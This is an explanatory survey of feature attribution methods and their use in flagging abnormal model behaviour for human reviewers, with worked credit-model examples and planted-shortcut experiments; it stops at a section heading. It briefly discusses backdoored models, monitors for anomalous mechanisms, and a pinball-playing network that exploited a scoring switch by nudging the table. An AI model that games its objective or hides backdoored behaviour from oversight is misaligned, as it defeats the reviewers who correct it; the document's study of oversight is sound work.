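# Feature attribution as a way to flag abnormal model behaviour for human review

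## What is a feature attribution, and how could it help a reviewer?

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a machine learning model's output. Researchers developed them to make opaque models easier to understand. Some also propose that the scores could warn the people overseeing a model when it has gone wrong, or when it has reached a correct answer for a bad reason.

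In a well-known case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent accuracy on a standard collection of photographs. They made heat maps of the pixels that counted most towards the label. On some horse pictures, the maps highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source, instead of the horse. Such tags were associated with horses in this collection. Removing the tag weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

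The labels were right, so someone who saw only them would have had no reason to object. The heat map gives that person a reason to doubt the classifier and to expect it to fail on pictures of horses without the tag and pictures of other things with it. Since the label on this photograph needs no correction, the sensible response is to send the classifier back to its developers.

A *model* is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a loan application, a passage of text) into an *output* (a label, a probability, more text) using rules learned from training examples. A *feature attribution* is a set of scores, one for each part, or feature, of the input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes the aim as finding how influential each feature is in the model's computation of the output. For a loan application, the scores might be +0.30 for missed payments and −0.12 for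 income, meaning that the missed payments raised the predicted risk and the income lowered it. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels or regions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook-style survey, also covers attributing outputs to training examples and to a model's parameters, but "feature attribution" without a qualifier refers to the input.

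The *reviewer* is the person who inspects a model's outputs and can accept, correct or escalate them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two typical kinds of reviewer: domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts, who are trained in how AI systems fail. A *flag* is a signal that sends a case to a reviewer.

### Kinds of abnormal behaviour

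"Abnormal" behaviour covers several things that have little in common except that a person should review them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates human oversight with a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage.

The most obvious abnormality is a wrong output, such as a low probability of a bleed for a scan that shows one. A radiologist who reads the scan independently can catch this error without an attribution. In other jobs, nobody can check the output when the model produces it. For example, a borrower can take months or years to default on a loan, and the reviewer has to judge the prediction before then.

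A model may produce a right output by relying on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. This is usually called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to follow his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the classifier with the source tags also used other shortcuts, recognising boats by the water and trains by the rails. A reviewer cannot detect a shortcut from outputs alone while it keeps working, or from an accuracy score if the test data contain the same accidental pattern as the training data.

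A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of open research problems, describes how researchers deliberately build models with backdoors to test whether safety measures can detect them. Even when the trigger is present, the output may look ordinary. For example, a fraud model with a backdoor could approve a payment because it carries a certain reference code, and that approval would look the same as any other.

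Unfamiliar or tampered inputs raise a similar difficulty. If the CT tool was trained only on adults' scans, it will still return a probability for a child's scan, and that probability will look like any other. A reviewer who also sees the scan may notice that it is a child's. Tampering is harder to spot, because an attacker can make changes too small for a person to see.

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives or in how the model uses them. It shows only across many cases, so a reviewer who sees one output at a time cannot detect it, however carefully they read. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects one report, from systemic oversight, in which a developer watches results over many cases and eventually retrains the model.

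Attributions are therefore most useful to a reviewer when the output looks fine. If an expert can see at once that an answer is wrong, attributions can at best help them reach the same correction faster.

### Reading attributions and scoring them

People use attributions in two ways, and arguments about attributions often shift between the two. A person can use the attribution to judge an individual case. For example, a radiologist sees which region of a scan raised the predicted probability and decides whether that region justifies the increase. A program can also compute a number from the attribution for every case, such as how unusual the pattern of scores is, and use it to select which cases a person sees.

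A program can use scores that a human reader could not interpret, because it only needs the scores to differ between normal and abnormal cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes an ambitious version of this called mechanistic anomaly detection, in which a monitor would flag an action that a model takes for abnormal reasons, even without a satisfactory description of those reasons. According to the review, current methods cannot yet do this because they identify which internal features are active but not which mechanisms are.

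People and programs also differ in what they compare an attribution with. A person uses knowledge of the world, while a program usually uses the attributions of other cases. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the source tag, so a program that searched for rare patterns might well have treated relying on the tag as one normal way of recognising a horse. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a person who knows what a horse is can become suspicious from a single image.

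Having people read every heat map does not scale, however. Lapuschkin and colleagues call expert inspection of individual heat maps laborious and costly, and they instead had a program sort the maps into groups for a person to examine. Combining the two is reasonable, but the program's selection and the person's reading still need separate tests. An experiment in which people read heat maps does not show whether a program could have selected the right cases. Even when a program selects well, the attributions the reviewer sees may be useless or misleading.

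### Oversight as signal detection

Both uses require separating a few abnormal cases from many normal ones on imperfect evidence. Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard framework for such judgments, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to the oversight of AI. The paper distinguishes a person's *sensitivity*, how well they can detect errors, from their *response bias*, how readily they report an error given some perceived evidence of one. Either can change without the other changing.

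The measurements are based on the *hit rate* (H), which is the share of abnormal cases that the reviewer or program flags, and the *false alarm rate* (F), which is the share of normal cases that it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 cases are abnormal, a *base rate* of 10%, and a reviewer without attributions flags 6 of the abnormal cases and 18 of the 90 normal ones. The table compares this result with three invented results for the same reviewer with attributions.

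| Reviewer | Abnormal cases flagged (of 10) | Normal cases flagged (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attributions | 6 | 18 | 78 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| With them, more willing to accept | 4 | 8 | 86 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| With them, less willing to accept | 8 | 36 | 62 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| With them, better at telling cases apart | 8 | 9 | 89 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

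The last two columns use the formulas that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give for sensitivity and for the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before responding:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0. In the first row, H is 0.6 and F is 0.2, so Z(H) = 0.25 and Z(F) = −0.84, which gives d′ = 1.1 and c = 0.3. A reviewer with a higher c wants more evidence before flagging, and so accepts more.

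The second row is worrying because correct decisions rise from 78 to 86 even though the reviewer misses six abnormal cases instead of four. Sensitivity is unchanged. The reviewer has become more willing to accept the model's output, which raises the number of correct decisions because most cases are fine. A reviewer who accepted everything would make 90 correct decisions but catch no abnormal cases. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*, and the number of correct decisions can rise even as overreliance gets worse.

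If a program gives each case a suspicion score, its hit rate depends on how high a score must be to raise a flag. The common summary of its performance is the *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 10 abnormal and 90 normal cases there are 900 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 means that the abnormal case has the higher score in about 700 of them. If the scores follow normal curves of equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under that assumption, the first three rows of the table have an AUROC of 0.78 and the last has 0.93. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and that choice depends heavily on the base rate of abnormal cases. With the hit and false alarm rates of the last row, 8 of 17 flags point to an abnormal case; at a base rate of 1%, only about 1 in 13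 would.

In an experiment by Benk and Miller, the type of help people received changed how willing they were to say yes, but had no significant effect on their sensitivity or overall accuracy. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who received the AI's recommendation required less evidence than unaided participants before they declared a theme present (c was lower by 0.19), and the estimated shift was larger, at 0.34, when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues. Participants who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as the unaided group. The participants were lay people solving a word puzzle, so the numbers will not carry over to a hospital. A "hit" also meant a theme found, not an AI error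 caught, so the result does not measure how many bad outputs people let through.

Papers differ in what they count as a hit, so the meaning of a positive or negative bias differs too. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is detecting correct advice, so a negative bias means a tendency to accept advice, the reverse of its meaning in the table above. The paper also makes a case for accepting advice, because taking more of it improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person. That is enough for many purposes, but a flag is meant to find the particular cases where the AI is wrong, and accepting more advice doesn't help with that.

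### What the idea requires

For an attribution to raise a reviewer's sensitivity, three things have to be true in sequence.

1. The attribution is faithful: the scores match what the model actually relied on, as opposed to what looks sensible to a person.
2. Abnormal cases look different from normal ones in the attribution.
3. The reviewer notices the difference and acts on it.

The success rates at each step multiply. Suppose the attribution is faithful for nine in ten abnormal cases, seven in ten of those faithful attributions look unusual, and the reviewer notices and acts on six in ten of the unusual ones. The reviewer would then catch 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%, of abnormal cases, even though each step succeeds more than half the time.

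Attributions are not always faithful. The Singapore Consensus calls current tools for attributing behaviour to input features "often unreliable", and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that explanation methods can give inaccurate or oversimplified accounts of what a model does. An unfaithful map can highlight the horse when the model relied on the tag, or the reverse. A program could perhaps tolerate some of this, since any score that shifts on abnormal inputs is useful for sorting cases. But the reviewer would then receive a suspicious case with an untrustworthy account of why it is suspicious.

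The second condition can fail even when the first holds. A model may rely on the right region of a scan and still misjudge it, and a faithful map of that mistake will look like a map of a correct diagnosis. Attributions for normal cases also vary a good deal. Lapuschkin and colleagues show a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, which gives very different heat maps for good decisions. If normal attributions are this diverse, an unusual one is only weak evidence of a problem, and flagging unusual ones will produce false alarms.

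The third condition concerns people and the organisations they work in. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant information is available to the overseer, and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention then requires someone who can act and an action that is feasible. The International AI Safety Report adds that people tend towards *automation bias*, placing more trust in an AI system than its designers intended. A heat map could reduce this bias by exposing a bad reason for an answer, or increase it by making a bad answer look well founded.

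Even a perfect attribution supplies only part of what oversight needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer must have causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An attribution can improve the overseer's knowledge, but it cannot give a junior loan officer the authority to overrule a score or keep a tired person attentive through a long shift in which almost nothing goes wrong. Organisations can also undo its benefit. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, and a reviewer working to such a target may understand a heat map and pass the case anyway.

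## How are attributions computed?

An attribution method starts with a model f and an input x made up of d features, and returns a score φᵢ for each feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write many of these methods in one general form, a simple stand-in for the model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The term φ₀ is the model's output on the *baseline* b, the reference input against which the method measures contributions, such as a black image or an average customer. Many methods aim for scores that account for the whole difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. This property is *completeness*:

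φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(b)

The same calculations can score components inside a network instead of parts of the input.

A small credit model shows how far the methods can differ. Let x₁ measure a customer's missed payments and x₂ their debts in collection, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the risk score be f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1). The customer under review has input (1, 1) and a score of 1, while the baseline customer, who has neither problem, has input (0, 0) and a score of 0. Either problem alone would raise the score to its maximum, so adding the other changes nothing. This is called *saturation*. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a two-input network with the same behaviour to show where several popular methods fail.

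### Gradients

The gradient is the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which measures how fast the output f changes when the feature xᵢ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed drawing these slopes as a saliency map. Computing the map takes a single backward pass, a calculation that runs from the output back to the input (Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*). The method works only on models whose slopes can be computed, which rules out decision trees, and it requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor may not give.

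For the credit customer, x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the cap, so a tiny change to either feature has no effect and the gradient is (0, 0). This correctly shows that a slightly better payment record would not lower the score. But the model did use payments and debts, since the score would be 0 without them, so a reviewer would be wrong to read the zeros as meaning it ignored them. A common variant called gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, also gives zeros. Many real models flatten gradually, so their slopes become small but not zero. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, f = 1 − e^(−5x), the output rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034.

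Gradient maps of images also tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise ε to the input many times and averages the gradients:

φᵢ = average over ε of ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

Some versions average the absolute sizes of the slopes. With N noisy copies, the method takes N backward passes and measures the effect of tiny changes at points near the input. In the credit example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each feature almost never brings the sum below 1, so the scores stay near zero. With a standard deviation of 1, about 24% of the copies fall below the cap and each feature scores 0.24. Someone has to choose the noise level, and a cleaner map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. SmoothGrad's developers judged their maps by eye because, as Chaszczewicz quotes them, there was "no ground truth" to measure against.

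### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, draws a straight line between the two, averages the slopes along it, and multiplies each average by the distance the feature has travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

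In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, so the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. It requires the same access to the model as a plain gradient.

In the credit example, the line runs through the points (α, α), where the features sum to 2α. Both slopes are 1 until the sum reaches the cap at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. Each slope therefore averages 0.5, and each feature changes by 1 along the line, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). A reviewer would correctly conclude that missed payments and debts contributed equally, but might also wrongly conclude that clearing the debts would halve the risk score, when it would stay at 1. The scores divide up the change from the baseline and do not predict what happens when one feature changes.

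The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness for any model with suitably well-behaved slopes. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of the slopes, each multiplied by its feature's distance. Adding up that rate along the whole line gives the total change in output, f(x) − f(b). If the computed scores add up to something far from this total, the calculation needs more points.

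But completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the features. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the same sum, and so does a path that changes one feature at a time. Raising x₁ to 1 first and then x₂ attributes the whole change to x₁, giving scores of (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values.

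### Passing the output back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, treats the output as a quantity to share out. It divides the output among the neurons that fed into it, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer before, and continues until it reaches the input. The basic rule is

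Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the *relevance*, or share, of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i (its numerical output) times the weight of its connection to j. A neuron that supplied 60% of j's input receives 60% of j's relevance. The relevances in every layer therefore sum to the model's output, which *What is relevant in a text document?* calls layer-wise conservation. When the denominator is close to zero, the shares become very large, so a common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to images of tissue and marks pixels that favour the predicted class in red and pixels that count against it in blue.

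LRP takes one backward pass but needs the network's weights and activations, and a suitable rule for each type of layer. Its scores for the credit customer depend on how a developer builds the model. If the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), the "max" neuron has an activation of 0 for this customer, so it receives no relevance under the ε-rule and the scores are (0, 0).

Another network could compute the same function as s − max(0, s − 1), where the neuron s is x₁ + x₂. The output of 1 is now 2 − 1, so s receives a relevance of 2 directly and −1 through the "max" neuron, for a total of 1, which the two features split as (0.5, 0.5). A reviewer would draw opposite conclusions from the two networks, even though they give every customer the same score.

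Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this should never happen, and call this requirement *implementation invariance*. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that SmoothGrad and SHAP do too. Both papers say that LRP does not. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP's compliance depends on the rules and the architecture. In the credit example, the result does depend on the rule, because both versions give (0, 0) if the constants in the network also take a share of the relevance.

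DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back the difference between each neuron's activation on the input and its activation on a baseline. In the first credit network, the "max" neuron has an activation of 1 on the baseline and 0 for the customer. This difference lets DeepLIFT give each feature a score of 0.5.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, stops before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose later layers contain *feature maps*, coarse grids that record where in the image some learned pattern appears. For a class c, the method computes a weight for each feature map Aᵏ by averaging the gradient of the class score over the map's Z positions. It then adds up the weighted maps, replaces negative totals with zero, and stretches the result over the image:

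αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM requires access to one inner layer and takes about as much computation as one backward pass. It shows which regions contained patterns that supported the class. The credit example has no regions, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it. On images the result is coarse. If the grid is 14 × 14 and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, and a small watermark shares its cell with its surroundings. The method also sets negative totals to zero, so the reviewer sees no evidence against the class.

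Averaging the gradients can also assign credit to the wrong part of the image. If a pattern appears only on the left of the image but the gradient is positive only on the right, the average is positive and the map highlights the left. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging for this reason.

### Removing parts of the input

The remaining methods only need to run the model on altered inputs, so a hospital or bank can apply them to a product whose internals it cannot inspect. Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image networks in 2013 by covering one part of a picture after another and recording the effect:

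φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Occlusion requires one run of the model for each feature or patch. In the credit example, replacing either feature with its baseline value of 0 leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives (0, 0). This is useful to a reviewer who suspects the debt record is a clerical error, because it shows that correcting the record would not change the score. But it explains the high score poorly, because either problem alone is enough to keep the score at 1.

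Conversely, occlusion overcounts when the output requires both features. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature to its baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the actual difference from the baseline output.

LIME removes many combinations of features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for a single prediction:

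1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Create thousands of variants with random parts missing (words deleted, patches greyed out) and run the model on each.
3. Give each variant a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula with a limited number of parts to the outputs, minimising the weighted squared error. Its coefficients are the attributions.

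The scores measure how much each part matters in a straight-line approximation of the model near this input. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about 10 minutes for a prediction by the Inception image network. Hardware has improved since, but running the model thousands of times per case still takes a lot of computation when every case has to be scored.

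The credit example has only four variants. The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In an unweighted fit, the slope for x₁ is the average output when x₁ is present (1) minus the average when it is absent (0.5), which is 0.5. The slope for x₂ is the same. The reviewer would reach the same conclusion as with integrated gradients. But the fitted formula, 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, gives this customer a risk of 1.25 instead of 1, and it is off by 0.25 for all four variants. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can measure this misfit and show it to the user.

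The weights change the slopes. If D² is the number of features removed, each slope is 0.27 at σ = 1 and 0.02 at σ = 0.5. The narrower the weighting, the closer LIME comes to the zero that occlusion gives. A reviewer could conclude that both problems mattered or that neither did, depending on a setting that the explanation does not normally display.

The choice of parts also limits LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose predictions cannot be explained by the presence or absence of image patches.

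### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley devised his values in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a model, the calculation adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when each arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over all groups of features that exclude i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

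In the credit example, x₁ and x₂ can be added in either order. Whichever is added first raises the score by 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5), which the reviewer should interpret in the same way as the integrated gradients result and which can mislead them in the same way.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, which sets the output. Shapley values give each feature half, because the output would be 0 if either were at its baseline. If a bank capped loans at the smaller of two limits, a reviewer who wanted to know which limit was binding would prefer integrated gradients, though Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference "somewhat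 subjective".

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values together with LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP under the name SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only scores in the general additive form that satisfy three conditions: the scores must account for the full output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. The proof takes the value function v as given and does not define what it means for a feature to be missing.

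Exact Shapley values require the output for every possible group of features, or 2^d groups. With 20 features that is over a million. Kernel SHAP reduces the cost by running LIME's regression on a sample of groups, with no limit on the number of features and with a particular weight for a group of size m:

weight = (d − 1) / [(number of groups of size m) × m × (d − m)]

The regression returns exact Shapley values if it includes every group of features. TreeSHAP computes exact values for collections of decision trees far faster by using the trees' structure, but it requires access to the trees. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight.

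| Method | Access needed | Cost for one case | What a score measures | Credit example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients | 1 backward pass | Effect of a tiny change | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 1 backward pass per noisy copy | Average effect of a tiny change nearby | Depends on noise |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Share of the change along a line from the baseline | (0.5, 0.5) |
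| LRP | Weights and activations | 1 backward pass | Share of the output passed back | Depends on network |
| Grad-CAM | One inner layer | 1 backward pass | Support from an image region | Does not apply |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | 1 run per feature | Effect of removing one feature | (0, 0) |
| LIME | Outputs only | Thousands of runs | Slope of a local linear fit | (0.5, 0.5) without weights |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only | At least 2^d runs | Average effect of adding the feature | (0.5, 0.5) |

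### Choices that change the scores

Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose that anyone who reports attributions should state the settings used to compute them. These settings are one reason methods often give different attributions for the same prediction.

The baseline is the most visible setting. If the credit reviewer compares the customer with someone who has missed payments but no debts, (1, 0), the two risk scores are equal and integrated gradients give (0, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5). Each result is correct for its baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

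For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because the classifier's scores for it are usually near zero. Sarpong and Commey think black is almost always the wrong choice and prefer a blurred or average image. One reason to avoid black is that integrated gradients then gives every black pixel a score of zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ = 0, even if the model relied on a black mark in the image. Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from real data makes the result less dependent on any one baseline but takes more computation.

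Most models cannot accept an input with a piece missing, so methods that remove a feature must replace it with something, such as a zero, an average, a grey patch or a value from another case. The resulting input may be unlike anything in the training data, for example a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model's output on such an input is unreliable, and a large attribution score may reflect the strangeness of the replacement more than the importance of the feature.

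When features are correlated, the choice of replacement values can change the scores substantially. Suppose half of a bank's customers are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0), and a model outputs x₁ without using x₂. The average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values for a customer at (1, 1) sum to 0.5. An *interventional* calculation replaces the unknown features with values from random customers. Knowing x₂ then makes no difference to the expected output, and the scores are (0.5, 0). A *conditional* calculation averages only over customers who match the known features. Everyone with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so learning x₂ alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the scores are (0.25, 0.25).

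A reviewer checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature needs the interventional answer, since the conditional one would flag a model that never uses x₂. But the interventional calculation runs the model on customers who do not exist, such as (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues object to it in risk management because of those impossible cases. A reviewer cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which version they have. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee initially defined SHAP conditionally, but that Kernel SHAP by default fills in missing feature values as though features were independent.

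Finally, the user has to choose which output to explain. A classifier produces a score for every class, and the pixels that support "horse" may differ from those that support "car". Even for one class, the method can explain either the probability or the raw score from which the model computes it. For example, suppose a model's raw score is −4 + 4x₁ + 4x₂ and its probability is the standard logistic function of that score. At (1, 1), the raw score is 4 and the probability is 0.98. The gradient of the raw score is (4, 4), but that of the probability is only (0.07, 0.07), because the logistic function flattens as it approaches 1. If a program flagged cases with unusually small gradients, using the probability would make it flag the model's most confident predictions.

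## Can people find a model's hidden shortcuts by looking at attributions?

Before releasing a model, a developer can inspect its attributions on many inputs to learn what it relies on. A shortcut affects many cases, so the developer needs to recognise it only once. The developer can then fix it by changing the training data or the model, which helps every later case.

### Shortcuts that audits have uncovered

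The source tags on horse pictures came from an audit of this kind. The photograph collection has 9,963 images, which people rarely look through in full, and nobody had noticed the tags before. Lapuschkin and colleagues then automated part of the search with a procedure called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute an LRP heat map for each image of interest, such as every horse picture.
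2. Shrink the maps to one small size, which speeds up the later steps.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, a method that links each map to the ones most like it and cuts the resulting network where the links are weakest.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump means that the groups are well separated, so the model may be using several distinct strategies.
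5. Have a person inspect the groups.

SpRAy found four groups of maps for the horse pictures. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in a second classifier, a neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had trained on the same collection. People had missed this shortcut when they inspected the network's heat maps for all 20 classes. The heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed the network's output. But the network accepted only square images, so the developers padded the borders of the others. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers changed the padding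 method, the network's output changed strongly.

In another of their audits, a network played a pinball video game better than people do. As training went on, its heat maps stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw that this was because the network was nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. On a real pinball table, the nudging would have registered as a tilt and ended the game.

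Other well-known cases follow the same pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2020 that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on markers outside the lungs.

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues planted a shortcut in recordings of emotional speech by adding coughs only to the clips labelled "happy". The model's AUROC for recognising happy clips rose from 0.76 to 0.94. The researchers computed attributions much as LIME does, by silencing random tenth-of-a-second segments in many copies of each clip. These attributions separated segments with coughs from those without at an average AUROC of 0.92.

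The researchers conclude that these scores would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. This is plausible because a cough is easy to recognise, but they tested the scores against known cough positions and did not ask anyone to find the problem by listening.

### Planting shortcuts on purpose

Researchers can't tell from success stories how often attributions reveal shortcuts, because nobody knows how many shortcuts the audits missed. They therefore train models with a known fault and check whether attributions reveal it. Most of the experiments below date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers much smaller than today's leading models.

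In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network could label the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. They then compared the heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. They measured how alike the maps looked with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. With a looser ideal map, which took into account how each method scored the background on its own, all 15 scored at least 0.78. The researchers concluded that attributions can reveal this kind of shortcut.

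Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the ideal map may be wrong. They found that a model trained on these pictures can also do well on the animals alone. If the model used both the dog and the bamboo, a map that highlights the dog is accurate, and the test penalises it unfairly.

Their own experiment removes the alternative. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels by coin toss, so nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. They then altered only the pictures with a positive label, by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring part of the image, or changing its brightness or hue. A model that ignores the alteration can expect to be right half the time, so one with 95% accuracy must be using it. The researchers measured the share of the total attribution that fell within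 the altered region F:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |φᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |φᵢ|

The share of attribution that falls in the altered region should be close to 100%. The researchers trained 100 models and computed heat maps for the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy, using plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered region. But that region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

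The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. But a model can also treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other label, and an accurate map would then have to highlight an empty corner. Even if a method produced such a map, a person would find it hard to interpret. The methods also did not reliably find faint alterations, which are the ones a developer would most need help to notice.

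The same paper tested attention weights, numbers inside some language models that researchers sometimes read as attributions. In a set of beer reviews, only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label. These words received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

### Suspected and unknown shortcuts

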